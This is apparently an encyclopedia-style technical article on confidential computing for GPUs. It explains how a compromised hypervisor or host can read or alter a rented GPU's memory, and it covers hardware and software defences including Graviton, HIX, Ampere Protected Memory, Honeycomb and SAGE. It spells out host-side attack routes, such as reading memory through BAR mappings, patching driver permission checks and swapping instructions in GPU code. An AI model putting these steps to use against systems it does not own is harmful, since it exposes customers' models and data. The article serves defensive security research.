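# Hardware Firewalls that Protect GPU Memory from a Compromised Hypervisor or Host Operating System

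## What a hostile host can do to a GPU, and why a driver cannot stop it

A hardware firewall for GPU memory is a circuit on a graphics processing unit (GPU) that allows or blocks each memory access based on its source and target address. Cloud companies rent out GPUs for artificial intelligence work, and on an ordinary server the company's system software can read anything a customer loads onto a rented GPU. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, was the first commercial GPU with firewalls to prevent this. These firewalls are part of confidential computing, a set of techniques that aim to keep data secret from a machine's owner while the machine processes it.

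### The parts of a GPU server

Several customers can share one physical cloud server. A program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines and decides which hardware each one gets. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The host is everything that controls the server from outside the customer's virtual machine: the hypervisor, the host operating system, the firmware that starts the computer, and the people who administer them.

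The GPU has its own processors and memory, and a bus called PCI Express (PCIe) connects it to the server's central processor (CPU). Software on the CPU reaches the GPU through address ranges set by base address registers (BARs). The software reads or writes an address in one of these ranges as if it were ordinary memory, and the bus carries the request to the GPU. On an NVIDIA GPU, one BAR gives access to the control registers, the small storage cells that set how the chip behaves, and another gives access to the GPU's memory.

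With direct memory access (DMA), the GPU reads or writes the server's main memory itself, without the CPU copying the data. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page ranks DMA as the greatest risk that a device poses to the integrity of a system. The usual guard is the IOMMU, a circuit between the devices and main memory that translates every address a device requests and checks it against a table. The operating system fills in that table, and it can also leave the IOMMU off, as *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out. Even when it is on, the IOMMU does little to protect a customer's data in GPU memory, because it limits what the GPU can reach in main memory but not what the CPU can reach in the GPU.

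When a customer rents a whole GPU, the hypervisor normally uses passthrough. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) defines this as assigning one or more entire physical GPUs directly to one virtual machine, whose own driver then has exclusive use of them. A driver is the software that operates a device for other programs. Exclusive use means that other drivers don't normally use the GPUs, but passthrough alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from accessing them.

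The virtual machine's main memory used to be just as exposed. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the host's traditional access to a customer's data as unlimited. Confidential virtual machines (VMs) changed this. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, two features of server CPUs, encrypt each confidential VM's memory with its own temporary key, and the CPU keeps the host and attached devices out of the private part of that memory. This protection covers the CPU and the memory it encrypts but does not extend across the bus to the GPU.

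*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU computes on plaintext, so code and data must be unencrypted in its memory while in use. For a language model, the valuable data are the weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the users' prompts, and the intermediate results of the computation. The largest intermediate result is often the KV cache, which stores what the model has already computed about each earlier piece of a conversation so that it doesn't have to repeat that work for every new word.

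A model's weights and cache share the GPU's memory, so storing fewer weights on a card leaves more room for the cache. In *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026), the owner of two consumer GPUs divided a model's sub-networks between the cards, so that each held fewer weights, and the room for the cache rose from 232,624 to 236,912 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). vLLM, the serving program in that test, keeps the weights loaded even when nobody is using the model, so anyone who can read the memory has as long as the service runs to copy the model.

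### Reading a customer's GPU from the host

On an ordinary Linux server with one GPU and no confidential computing features enabled, the host can access the customer's data in four steps. The first three are a normal part of GPU passthrough.

1. The administrator detaches the GPU from the host's driver and attaches it to VFIO, the part of Linux that hands devices to virtual machines. This takes two short commands.
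2. The hypervisor obtains the GPU's BARs from VFIO as regions that it can map into its own memory, and passes them on to the customer's virtual machine. It also fills in the IOMMU's table so that the GPU's DMA reaches that machine's memory.
3. The customer starts the virtual machine, loads NVIDIA's driver inside it, copies a model to the GPU and begins to answer prompts.
4. The hypervisor reads the GPU's memory through the BAR mapping that it has held since step 2.

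The GPU cannot distinguish a read in step 4 from a read by the customer's driver in step 3, since both arrive as PCIe requests from the same CPU. Gu and colleagues state that when the H100's protections are off, administrators on the host can freely read and change both the control registers and the GPU's memory. Programs other than the hypervisor can do this too. Linux presents every PCI device as a directory of files, with one file for each BAR, and the kernel documentation page *Accessing PCI device resources through sysfs* describes how an ordinary program can map those files and operate the device with them.

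Making the virtual machine confidential would not change any of this. The CPU would encrypt the customer's main memory, but step 4 does not access main memory.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that an attacker can find a specific program in raw GPU memory and change it. From the CPU, they scanned the memory of an NVIDIA Tesla card for the instructions of a program running on the GPU, found them in 3.1 seconds, and replaced the additions with subtractions. If the program's main loop was larger than 32 KB, its results changed immediately. The GPU ran a smaller program from an instruction cache (a small, fast copy on the chip), so its results didn't change until the researchers emptied the cache by writing to control registers. The card is many generations old and had only a few gigabytes of memory, so the timing does not carry over to a modern GPU, but the method still applies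 wherever the host can reach memory and registers. The experiment also shows that the host can write to GPU memory as well as read it, so an attacker who can read a model's weights could also alter them and change the model's answers.

The host can also reach GPU memory indirectly. A GPU receives commands through queues called channels, each with page tables that determine which parts of GPU memory the channel can access. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how the driver writes these tables through the BARs, and how an attacker in the driver's position could map a customer's memory into the attacker's own channel and then command the GPU to fetch the data. According to the paper, dividing one GPU into several virtual ones does not help, because the hypervisor controls which virtual machine gets which virtual device.

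### Putting the check in a driver

Suppose NVIDIA added a rule to its host driver that no program may map GPU memory belonging to a customer. The rule would stop an administrator's careless command or a user without special rights. But someone who controls the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, could get around it in at least three ways.

The first is to patch out the check while the driver is running. A driver is a kernel module, so its code sits in main memory with the rest of the kernel, where any other module can overwrite it. Zhu and colleagues did this to NVIDIA's closed-source driver. Their module overwrote the code that checks permissions when a program asks to share main memory with the GPU, then unloaded itself. The driver kept working normally for other users. After a prearranged series of faulty requests activated the bypass, an unprivileged program could have the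 GPU read or change any page of main memory. That check protected main memory from the GPU rather than GPU memory from the host, but a check on GPU memory would be the same sort of code in the same place. The attack required the right to load a module only briefly, and a server's administrator always has that right.

An attacker can also install a different driver, and doesn't have to write it from scratch because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules. Owners of consumer GPUs have already removed a memory-access rule this way. On these cards, NVIDIA's driver blocks peer-to-peer access, which lets GPUs read and write each other's memory directly. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* describes how the owner of two cards installed a community version of the driver that forces the feature on, relaxed the IOMMU's isolation with a kernel boot setting,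 and restarted. NVIDIA's status tool then listed the link as working. A forum post, *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, reports the same result on newer cards. The rule seems meant to separate cheap products from expensive ones, so its removal tells us little about how hard NVIDIA would work to protect a security boundary. But it does show that the driver enforced the rule and the hardware did not.

The third way is to bypass the driver. Step 4 above made no call to any GPU driver on the host, so no check in such a driver could have refused the attacker's request.

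Linux has a serious software defence against these attacks, called kernel lockdown. The *kernel_lockdown(7)* man page lists what it forbids, including direct access to PCI BARs, loading modules without a valid signature, and using several tools that inspect or change a running kernel. It switches on automatically when the server starts in Secure Boot mode, in which the firmware runs only signed software. Lockdown does much to close all three routes to an intruder who has only administrator rights in the operating system.

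But lockdown is part of the kernel, and it depends on a firmware setting. In its *Lockdown* support note, Red Hat tells customers who want to turn lockdown off to disable Secure Boot in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. Anyone who owns the server, or has broken into its firmware, can therefore turn lockdown off.

A customer could demand proof that the host started with a locked-down kernel. This would help, but it would put the whole host kernel and the hypervisor into the trusted computing base, which is the set of all hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. One exploitable bug anywhere in those millions of lines would then expose the GPU. Reshetova and Bilbao give this large attack surface as the reason for leaving the host outside the trusted computing base of a confidential VM. They stress that leaving it out implies no belief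 that the host is malicious; an honest cloud company can still have a vulnerable hypervisor.

A second GPU driver, the guest driver, runs inside the confidential VM and deserves trust. It may come from the same published source code as a driver on the host; NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with the open version of its kernel modules. But the CPU blocks the host from the confidential VM's private memory, so the host cannot patch the guest driver as Zhu and colleagues patched theirs. Wang and Oswald (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that most designs for trustworthy GPU computing rely on such CPU protection to keep the driver safe.

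The guest driver cannot block step 4 either. When the hypervisor reads a BAR, the request goes from the CPU across the bus to the GPU, and no code in the customer's virtual machine runs along the way. Neither driver can stop the read, because the attacker controls the host driver and the request bypasses the guest driver. The read must reach the GPU, which is the argument for putting the check there.

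### The attacker, and what the protection leaves out

What such a check must withstand depends on the attacker. Gu and colleagues set out a demanding threat model for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The attacker may control the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, read host memory, and watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. The attacker may also flash different firmware onto the GPU, reassign it from one confidential VM to another, detach and reattach it, or pull it out of the server.

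The list includes the management controller, a small second computer on the server's motherboard with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it for remote repairs. It lets them see the screen, cut the power and update the firmware of the server and the GPU without involving the host operating system. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the consequences potentially catastrophic if an attacker gains this access.

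The threat also includes some simple hardware attacks. Engineers routinely connect analysers to a PCIe slot to record everything that crosses it. An attacker can also insert a circuit board, called an interposer, between a chip and its socket or slot. NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against interposers on PCIe and on the server's main memory, though for main memory NVIDIA depends on what the CPU maker provides.

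Denial of service is out of scope because no firewall on the GPU could prevent it. The host allocates processor time, memory and network access, and it can withhold any of them or disconnect the GPU's power. To keep such an attack from helping the host steal data, the design uses temporary encryption keys that are lost when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

Opening the chip package is also out of scope. A data-centre GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processors, over very short connections, whereas the CPU's main memory is connected by copper tracks across a circuit board, which an attacker can tap far more easily. Gu and colleagues judge that opening and probing the package would probably destroy the silicon. Volos and colleagues made the same assumption four years before the H100, and also excluded the possibility of someone adding a malicious layer of silicon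 during assembly. Excluding attacks that open the package allows the GPU to keep its memory in plaintext and run at full speed.

The remaining gap is a compromised confidential VM. Gu and colleagues list this attack first among the ways in, but the GPU has no defence against it. The confidential VM holds the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM can send the GPU commands that are indistinguishable from the customer's. An attacker could plausibly do this in several ways. Gu and colleagues cite many published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, which AMD and Intel have had to fix with firmware and microcode updates. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail, or an ordinary bug in the customer's own software, could also give an attacker control.

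Volos and colleagues did not cover side channels, which reveal secrets through timing or other by-products of a computation. NVIDIA addresses part of the problem by switching off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, when its memory firewalls are active, because the counts could reveal something about what the customer's program is doing.

### Four conditions for a check in hardware

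Moving the check onto the GPU is not enough. PixelVault, an earlier research design, kept encryption keys in the registers of a running GPU program and was meant to protect them even from an attacker in full control of the host. It assumed that nobody could stop such a program and inspect its registers unless the programmer had built it for debugging. This was true under version 4.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, but only because the software lacked a debugger that could attach to any running program. Version 5.0 added one, and Zhu and colleagues used it to read an encryption key out of a program modelled on PixelVault.

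The researchers found a related weakness in the small auxiliary processors on the GPU. These ran whatever code the host's driver loaded at start-up, so they loaded their own. A host that can replace the firmware governing a hardware check controls that check.

Taken together, the attacks imply that a check in hardware protects the customer only under four conditions.

1. Every route into the memory passes the check. The BARs are the obvious route, but there are also the page tables, DMA from other devices and other GPUs, the management controller, and the ports that engineers use for debugging. The attacker needs only one that the designers forgot. Outsiders cannot easily make the list for them, either: some of the registers with which Zhu and colleagues emptied the instruction cache had no documentation connecting them with the cache at all.

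2. The host cannot relax the check without erasing the contents. A lock that the host could never open would be impractical, because the owner has to update firmware, recover from crashes and rent the same GPU to a next customer who may not want the protection. The workable rule is that any such change first wipes the memory and the keys. Otherwise the host could wait until the customer had loaded a model, restart the GPU with the check off, and go straight to step 4.

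3. The customer can verify that the check is on. The host supplies the GPU and carries every message to and from it, so it could offer one with the check disabled, or a piece of software posing as a GPU. Asking a program for the GPU's status proves nothing. On the two patched consumer cards, the library that vLLM consulted went on reporting peer-to-peer access as unsupported when it was in fact working, and a one-line edit made vLLM stop asking. A customer needs an attestation report, which is a statement about the chip's identity, firmware and settings that the chip itself signs with a key the host cannot obtain.

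4. Whatever may leave the memory is encrypted and authenticated. On an ordinary PCIe bus the GPU cannot tell a BAR read by the customer from one by the hypervisor, so the check has to block both, and the guest driver then needs another way to deliver prompts and collect answers. That way leads across a bus that the host can watch. Encryption hides the content, and authentication exposes any change to it. The two sides must also count their messages, or the host could record a valid one and send it again later. Even then the host can see when messages pass and roughly how large they are.

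## Three designs before the H100: Graviton, HIX and Ampere Protected Memory

A hypervisor's read of GPU memory starts in the CPU, passes through the root complex (the circuit that connects the CPU to the PCIe bus) and ends in the GPU. Hardware could check the read at any of these points. Of two research designs that preceded the H100, Graviton put the check on the GPU, while HIX put it in the CPU and the root complex so that the GPU needed no changes. NVIDIA then built a partial protection, Ampere Protected Memory, from a mechanism it had designed to stop people copying films.

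### Graviton: the GPU keeps track of who owns each page

When a GPU driver allocates memory, it decides where an object will go and writes the page tables that map it there. Graviton, by Volos and colleagues, leaves the first job with the driver and gives the second to the command processor, the unit on the GPU that fetches commands from the channels and forwards them to the rest of the chip. The driver can then stay on the untrusted host, because it can request a mapping but can't create one.

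Graviton divides the GPU's memory into three regions. The CPU can read and write the unprotected region through the BARs, as on any GPU. The driver can choose where objects go in the protected region, but a range check in the GPU's PCIe controller blocks all CPU reads and writes there. Neither the CPU nor the GPU's own compute and copy engines can access the hidden region, where the command processor keeps its records and keys. The host sets the size of each region at start-up. If it makes the protected region too small, it only stops customers from using that region, and denial of service is out of scope.

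For every 4 KB page in the protected region, the command processor records which channel owns the page, whether it is free, how many channels share it, and whether it is locked. Each record takes 64 bits, so a GPU with 6 GB of memory needs about 12 MB for the records.

The customer's software runs where the host can't read it, either under CPU protection or on the customer's own premises. To open a protected channel, the software sends the GPU a public key. The GPU's command processor generates a secret key for the channel, encrypts it with the public key, and returns it in a signed statement that also gives the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on. The channel then accepts only commands encrypted with the secret key and numbered in sequence, so the host can't forge, drop, repeat or reorder them.

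1. The customer's software asks the driver for memory. The driver picks some pages and asks the command processor to map them into the customer's channel.
2. The command processor looks up each page. If the page is free, it records the customer's channel as the owner, locks the page, and writes the page table itself.
3. It produces a summary of the new mappings and authenticates it with the channel's key. The driver delivers the summary but can't alter it unnoticed.
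4. The customer's software checks in the summary that the pages lie in the protected region, and only then copies anything into them.

An attacker who controls the driver might try to get access to a page that holds a model's weights. Mapping the page into the attacker's own channel fails, because the page is recorded as belonging to an owner with a different public key. The attacker can't have the page unmapped first, because it is locked and an unmapping request needs a code that only the holder of the customer's key can compute. Editing the page tables through a BAR fails because they are also in the protected region.

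The attacker can still destroy the customer's whole channel. Graviton allows this without the customer's consent because a crashed program would otherwise hold its memory forever. The customer loses the work, but the command processor wipes the pages before anyone else can map them, so the attacker gets only blank memory.

The driver doesn't have the key to any customer's channel, so Graviton gives it special channels for sending mapping requests. The page tables for these channels are in unprotected memory. The command processor lets the special channels configure other channels but blocks any command from them to the copying or computing engines, because the driver could otherwise use those engines to fetch protected data.

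Volos and colleagues considered stricter designs and rejected them because of their overhead. Checking ownership at every address translation, as Intel's CPUs do for protected programs, would leave much of a GPU idle, because GPUs are sensitive to delays in translation. Encrypting the GPU's memory and checking its integrity would use up capacity and bandwidth. Graviton checks ownership only when a mapping changes, so the cores, the memory management unit and the memory controller need no modification. Volos and colleagues describe the added hardware as relatively simple, while Wang and Oswald call the changes non-trivial and point out that such designs take a long time to reach production. Both descriptions seem fair, because the changes are small but only a GPU manufacturer can make them.

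Graviton protects programs as well as data. The customer's software first copies a small decryption program to the GPU in plaintext. It then requests an authenticated digest (a short fingerprint) of the memory holding that program from the command processor and compares it with the expected digest. If they match, the software uses the program to decrypt everything that follows, including the customer's own GPU programs.

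### What the Graviton prototype measured

The command processors in NVIDIA's GPUs are not programmable, so the researchers had to emulate the one Graviton requires. Their software translated each new command into a series of existing commands that interrupted the CPU, and code on the host then carried out the checks. The prototype gave a rough estimate of Graviton's speed but couldn't demonstrate that the design resists an attacker, because the checks ran on the host they were meant to keep out.

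Graviton's abstract gives an overhead of 17–33%. The 17% is for training and testing a small image classifier on a GTX Titan Black, and it assumes a hardware decryption engine that didn't exist. In the emulation as built, the classifier ran 73% slower during initialisation, 57% in testing and 53% in training. It launches many short GPU programs, and each secure launch added 9.2 microseconds, about 3 of which were spent decrypting the command in software. The researchers assumed the hardware engine would take about 30 nanoseconds, which reduced the overall overhead to 17%. A second neural network ran 33% slower, and an option-pricing program 26%.

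Encryption and authentication increased the time to copy 64 MB to the GPU from 11 milliseconds to 177. The researchers attribute this to the GPU's lack of instructions for the cipher and the CPU's lack of instructions for the hash function. The emulation overstated some other overheads because every check had to cross the PCIe bus. The real overhead of a Graviton GPU could therefore be higher or lower than measured.

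Volos and colleagues left protection across several GPUs to future work. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues criticised the proposals of the time for leaving out side channels, and demonstrated a new side-channel attack. Controlling access to memory pages by owner does not hide when the GPU is busy or for how long.

### HIX: guarding the road to an unmodified GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, which was designed to protect unmodified commercial GPUs. HIX extends SGX, an Intel CPU feature that lets a program set up an enclave, an area of its memory that the CPU prevents even the operating system from accessing. HIX moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into a dedicated GPU enclave. A customer's program runs in a separate enclave and sends its requests to the GPU enclave. The hardware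 must then prevent any other software on the CPU from reaching the GPU.

The CPU's memory management unit does part of this job. It translates the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones, using page tables that the operating system writes. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore normally map the GPU's registers into any program. HIX adds a table, which no software can access, that lists which enclave owns the GPU and which virtual address belongs to each of the GPU's physical addresses. Before the CPU accepts a new translation that leads to the GPU, it checks that the running program is the GPU enclave and that both addresses match the table. If either check fails, the CPU denies the access, so the hypervisor's read doesn't reach the bus.

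This protection would be useless if the operating system could map those physical addresses to another device. The BARs and the routing registers between the CPU and the GPU determine which device responds at each address, and system software can normally rewrite them. An attacker could redirect the guarded addresses to another device, and the GPU enclave might then agree on a secret key with that device. So when the GPU enclave takes ownership of the GPU, the root complex starts discarding every request to change the GPU's address map or the routing between the CPU and the GPU. The enclave also measures the existing settings, in case someone changed them beforehand.

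Software normally finds the size of a BAR by writing all ones to it, but the lock makes the root complex discard that write too. Jang and colleagues suggest an exception for this one value.

An attacker might try to get around the locks by killing the GPU enclave. The hardware still lists the dead enclave as the owner, so no other program, including a new GPU enclave, can use the GPU. Only a full shutdown and restart releases the GPU, and that resets its memory and registers. HIX therefore meets the condition that the host can't relax the check without erasing the contents, but if the enclave crashes, the GPU is unusable until someone restarts the server.

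HIX protects DMA separately, by encrypting and authenticating the data, because the operating system controls the DMA buffers and the IOMMU's table. The customer's enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU agree on a shared key. The customer's enclave encrypts the data once, the GPU copies the ciphertext into its own memory, and a program on the GPU decrypts it there.

### HIX's overhead, and the attacks it leaves open

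Jang and colleagues emulated the new CPU and root complex in KVM and QEMU, which together run virtual machines on Linux, and connected a real NVIDIA GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. On nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks, HIX was 26.8% slower on average than the same open-source GPU software without protection.

The slowdown varied widely between programs. A program that solves systems of linear equations, which does a lot of computation on little data, ran at almost its normal speed. A path-finding program that sends 256 MB to the GPU and does little computation on it took about two and a half times as long as normal. Multiplying two matrices with 11,264 rows and columns took 47.8 seconds instead of 44.9, while adding them took 4.9 seconds instead of 2.1. Both operations move the same amount of data, but multiplication involves far more computation, so encryption accounts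 for a smaller share of its running time. This is encouraging for language models, which load their weights once and then use them for a long time.

As with Graviton, the emulation supports the performance figures better than the security claims. Jang and colleagues defend the security claims by going through a list of attacks and arguing that each would fail, provided that SGX works as intended and nobody physically attacks the CPU or GPU.

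HIX does not protect against physical attacks, which is a serious limit. Someone with special hardware can inject a request directly into the PCIe bus, bypassing the checks HIX makes in the CPU, and an unmodified GPU will obey it. In reviewing earlier designs, Gu and colleagues single out this lack of protection on the bus and in GPU memory. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 includes interposers on PCIe, so HIX would not have met it. By the same reasoning, a management controller with its own connection to the GPU would bypass the CPU's checks too.

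HIX also doesn't support direct transfers between PCIe devices, so protected GPUs can't exchange data directly. It doesn't address side-channel attacks, and all of a program's data must fit in GPU memory before the program starts. The same approach could protect other accelerators on the bus without changing them, but it would still need a new CPU, so "commodity" in the paper's title applies only to the GPU.

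### A rule designed for films

NVIDIA could change the GPU itself, and its chips already had part of what it needed. To play a protected film, a GPU has to decrypt and decode it, which briefly leaves unencrypted frames in its memory that could be copied. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these frames in a video protected region (VPR). A GPU has several engines, units that each do one kind of work, such as copying or general computation. The region's central rule is that an engine that reads from it faults if it then tries to write anywhere else. The only exception is a secured display engine, which can read the frames and send them to a screen over HDMI or DisplayPort.

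With this rule, the hardware doesn't have to track individual bytes. Once an engine has read from the region, anything it writes might contain part of the film, so all its output has to stay inside. A program can still shrink a frame if it writes the smaller frame back to the region, but writing it to ordinary memory causes a fault.

NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which combine a CPU and a GPU, have a region of the same name. In patches for the Linux kernel, the NVIDIA engineer Thierry Reding writes that the CPU cannot access this region and that it is used for both the decrypted stream and the decoded frames. The region is one unbroken block of memory, and Reding explains that a single pair of registers sets its start and size. An access check for such a region is simple to build because it only has to compare an address with two limits.

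Without the rule about engines, blocking the CPU's access to the region would not be enough. The host couldn't read the frames through a BAR, but it could order a copy engine to copy them to main memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023), a patent application, describes the two protections separately. One blocks other devices from the protected memory, and the other stops the GPU's computing engines from writing outside that memory once they have accessed it.

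The film rule places no limit on what an engine may write into the region, or on which program it runs there. This hardly matters for a film, because the studio wants to prevent copying and loses nothing if viewers corrupt the picture on their own screens.

### Ampere Protected Memory

When CPU makers began to offer confidential computing, several people at NVIDIA wondered whether the VPR, or something like it, could also protect computation. NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, which include the A100, had the building blocks for a partial version, and new firmware could combine them. The company named the result Ampere Protected Memory (APM) so that nobody would mistake it for full confidential computing.

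APM replaced the display engine's exception with one for SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU. Only SEC2 could read inside the protected region and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote there. Any other engine that tried to write outside the region faulted. On the H100, however, SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, according to Gu and colleagues.

Microsoft, which worked with NVIDIA on the feature, has described how data entered the protected region. When the A100 started in confidential mode, it set aside part of its memory as this region and blocked direct access from the host and from other GPUs. The driver in the customer's virtual machine requested an attestation report, which SEC2 signed, and checked that the GPU was a genuine NVIDIA device with known firmware. The driver and SEC2 then established a session key, a temporary secret shared only between them.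 The driver encrypted the data and placed them in memory that the GPU could reach, and SEC2 decrypted them into the protected region, where GPU programs could use them in plaintext.

To see what APM did and didn't protect, suppose a hospital's model scores a scan by multiplying two measurements by two weights and adding the results. The measurements are 3 and 1, the weights are 2 and 4, and a score above 5 means a specialist should look at the scan. The driver encrypts all four numbers, and SEC2 decrypts them into the protected region. APM did not hide code, so assume the program for the arithmetic travels to the GPU in plaintext and the host can read and change it on the way.

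The host first tries to steal the measurements. A read through a BAR fails because the CPU can't access the region. The host then adds to the program an instruction that copies the measurements into ordinary GPU memory. The computing engine reads the 3 and the 1 but faults when it tries to write them outside the region. If SEC2 copies them out, they are encrypted with a key that the host doesn't have, so they remain confidential.

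The host has read the program's code in transit, which reveals how the hospital calculates its score. A company might want to keep that method as secret as the weights.

Next, the host violates the integrity of the code by changing the addition to a subtraction, as Zhu and colleagues did on their Tesla card. The correct score is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10, but the altered program computes 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2. It reads and writes only inside the region, so nothing faults. SEC2 encrypts the 2 as it would have encrypted the 10, and the hospital receives a properly encrypted answer indicating that no specialist is needed.

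The data loses its integrity too, because the host can add an instruction that replaces the weight 2 with 0, which is also a write inside the region. Even if the original program runs again afterwards, it computes 0 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 4, and the scan still falls below the threshold.

Control over the code could in principle weaken confidentiality too. The host could supply a program that reads one secret bit and runs longer if the bit is 1 than if it is 0, then learn the bit by measuring how long the GPU stays busy. The film rule blocks writes but not delays. Graviton and HIX also ignored side channels, but an attacker there would have had to learn from the timing of the customer's own program, whereas an attacker under APM could write a program designed to leak the secret.

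Microsoft says that with APM, only "authenticated and encrypted traffic" could enter or leave the region. This is too strong if it implies that the host could not influence what happened inside. In the same description, Microsoft promises to protect both confidentiality and integrity only in Hopper, the next generation of GPUs, which includes the H100.

### The Azure preview

Microsoft offered APM to selected customers of Azure, its cloud service, in the spring of 2022. In its announcement, *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*, Microsoft promised virtual machines with up to four A100s, secure boot and a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loaded when it started.

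These features help a customer check how the virtual machine started, but they don't hide its memory from the hypervisor. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) list the preview's isolation technology as Trusted Launch, Azure's name for this combination. They contrast it with the SEV-SNP confidential VMs that Azure planned to use with the H100, and they describe the preview's GPU attestation as partial.

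The preview let customers try the GPU's half of the protection, but without SEV-SNP it could not have kept their data from a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor could have read the data in the virtual machine's main memory, or taken the driver's copy of the session key from there and decrypted everything that crossed the bus. Neither attack required access to the protected region on the GPU.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud report strong interest from companies in many industries, along with feedback about the preview's known limitations. Its successor added the CPU-side protection that the preview lacked. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023), published on 15 November, invited customers to try virtual machines that combined the H100 with SEV-SNP.

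## Protecting GPUs that have no firewall: Honeycomb, SAGE, StrongBox and CAGE

Graviton needed a new GPU and HIX needed a new CPU, so neither worked on existing hardware. Honeycomb, SAGE, StrongBox and CAGE leave the GPU unchanged and protect it with software that uses features CPU makers had already built or announced.

The best argument for protecting GPUs with software is that it takes less time than developing new hardware. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao et al., 2023) argues that software checks might counter new attacks much faster than new hardware could. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) adds that comparable protection on ordinary CPUs took over a decade to become widely usable. Software can also protect GPUs that are already installed, and its developers can fix a mistake with an update, while a mistake in silicon may last as long as the chip. SAGE also needs no secret key inside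 the GPU, which is an advantage because attackers have extracted such keys from hardware before. The owner of a GPU with built-in attestation could run software checks as well, and an attacker would then have to defeat both.

*ShadowScope* (2025) argues that hardware and software defences for GPU programs often slow the programs down a lot and stop only some attacks. The criticism that they stop only some attacks is harder to answer than the one about speed, which fits Graviton and HIX better than the designs below, most of which slow programs by a few per cent.

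### Honeycomb: proving where a GPU program can write

Honeycomb uses static analysis to examine every GPU program before running it, working out what the program can do from its code alone. Its validator reads the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A GPU program runs as thousands of threads, which execute the same instructions on different data. Each thread usually calculates its memory addresses from its own number. Take a program that fills a block of memory with one value, using 128 groups of 256 threads. Thread *l* of group *g* writes four bytes at

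address = base + 4 × (256 × *g* + *l*)

Since *g* is at most 127 and *l* at most 255, the last write starts 131,068 bytes after the base and ends 131,072 bytes after it. Honeycomb lets a customer's program modify only a private region at the bottom of its address space. The validator can therefore accept this program on the condition that the base lies at least 131,072 bytes below the top of that region. The base is unknown until the program starts, so Honeycomb checks the condition at each launch.

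The validator also proves that, in every possible run, the program never reads leftover values from registers or jumps to an unexpected place in its code. The analysis fails for some addresses, such as when the program reads a number from memory and uses it as the next address. In those cases, the developer has to add a check that runs with the program.

Static analysis protects customers from each other's programs, but it can't stop the hypervisor from reading GPU memory through a BAR, because that read involves no GPU program. To protect customers from the host, Honeycomb relies on two small monitors. One runs inside each customer's confidential VM, under SEV-SNP, where it launches only validated programs and encrypts data on its way to the GPU. The other runs beneath the GPU driver in a separate virtual machine. It intercepts the driver's requests and records who owns each page of GPU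 memory, much as Graviton's command processor does.

The driver and the operating system can then stay outside the trusted computing base. Mai and colleagues count about 83,000 lines of trusted code, compared with 1.5 million for the parts of Linux that a GPU program normally depends on. The customer must still trust the CPU, the GPU and its firmware, and the path between the second monitor and the GPU. The design secures that path with SEV-TIO, an AMD feature that extends the protection of confidential VMs to devices. On a server without SEV-TIO, the monitor can start before any untrusted software and set the IOMMU and the PCIe switches to block other routes to the GPU. The customer must then also trust the boot firmware, and only tamper sensors protect against someone who inserts requests on the bus.

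If all of this works, a malicious hypervisor can deny service or observe timing but can't read the GPU's memory. The prototype lacked this protection because Mai and colleagues had trouble passing their AMD RX 6900 XT into a protected virtual machine, so they ran the driver's virtual machine without SEV-SNP. A hostile hypervisor on that server could have altered the second monitor and then read the GPU's memory.

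The performance results are more solid. Across 23 applications, running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on the standard software. Some programs ran faster because the researchers had written a simpler driver. The language model BERT ran 2% slower, and training a small GPT model took no longer than normal. These models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the validator could prove the matrix programs safe without adding any checks. Encryption cut the peak rate of copying data between the host and the GPU from 10.63 to 2.20 gigabytes per second, which matters mainly for programs that move data constantly.

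Honeycomb also lets two customers who don't trust each other exchange plaintext on the GPU, which strict isolation makes difficult. It can allow this because it has validated every program on the GPU. The exchange is up to 529 times faster than going through an encrypted buffer in main memory.

This approach requires extra work from developers. The small GPT model needed 1,529 launch conditions and 44 added checks, though a script could write most of the conditions. AMD publishes no specification for starting the card, so the researchers recorded a normal start and studied the driver's source code to learn what the monitor should allow. While doing this, they found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers confirmed and fixed.

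### SAGE: timing a program to find out whether it is genuine

SAGE addresses a different problem, which is that an ordinary GPU cannot give customers a signed report showing that it is running their program. SAGE uses timing measurements in place of the signature. A trusted program called the verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same server as the GPU. The prototype uses an NVIDIA A100.

1. The verifier copies a checking program to the GPU, sends it random numbers and starts timing.
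2. The checking program calculates a checksum of its own code. The random numbers affect the order in which it reads the code, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The verifier calculates the same checksum. It accepts the GPU's answer only if the answer is correct and arrived before a deadline.
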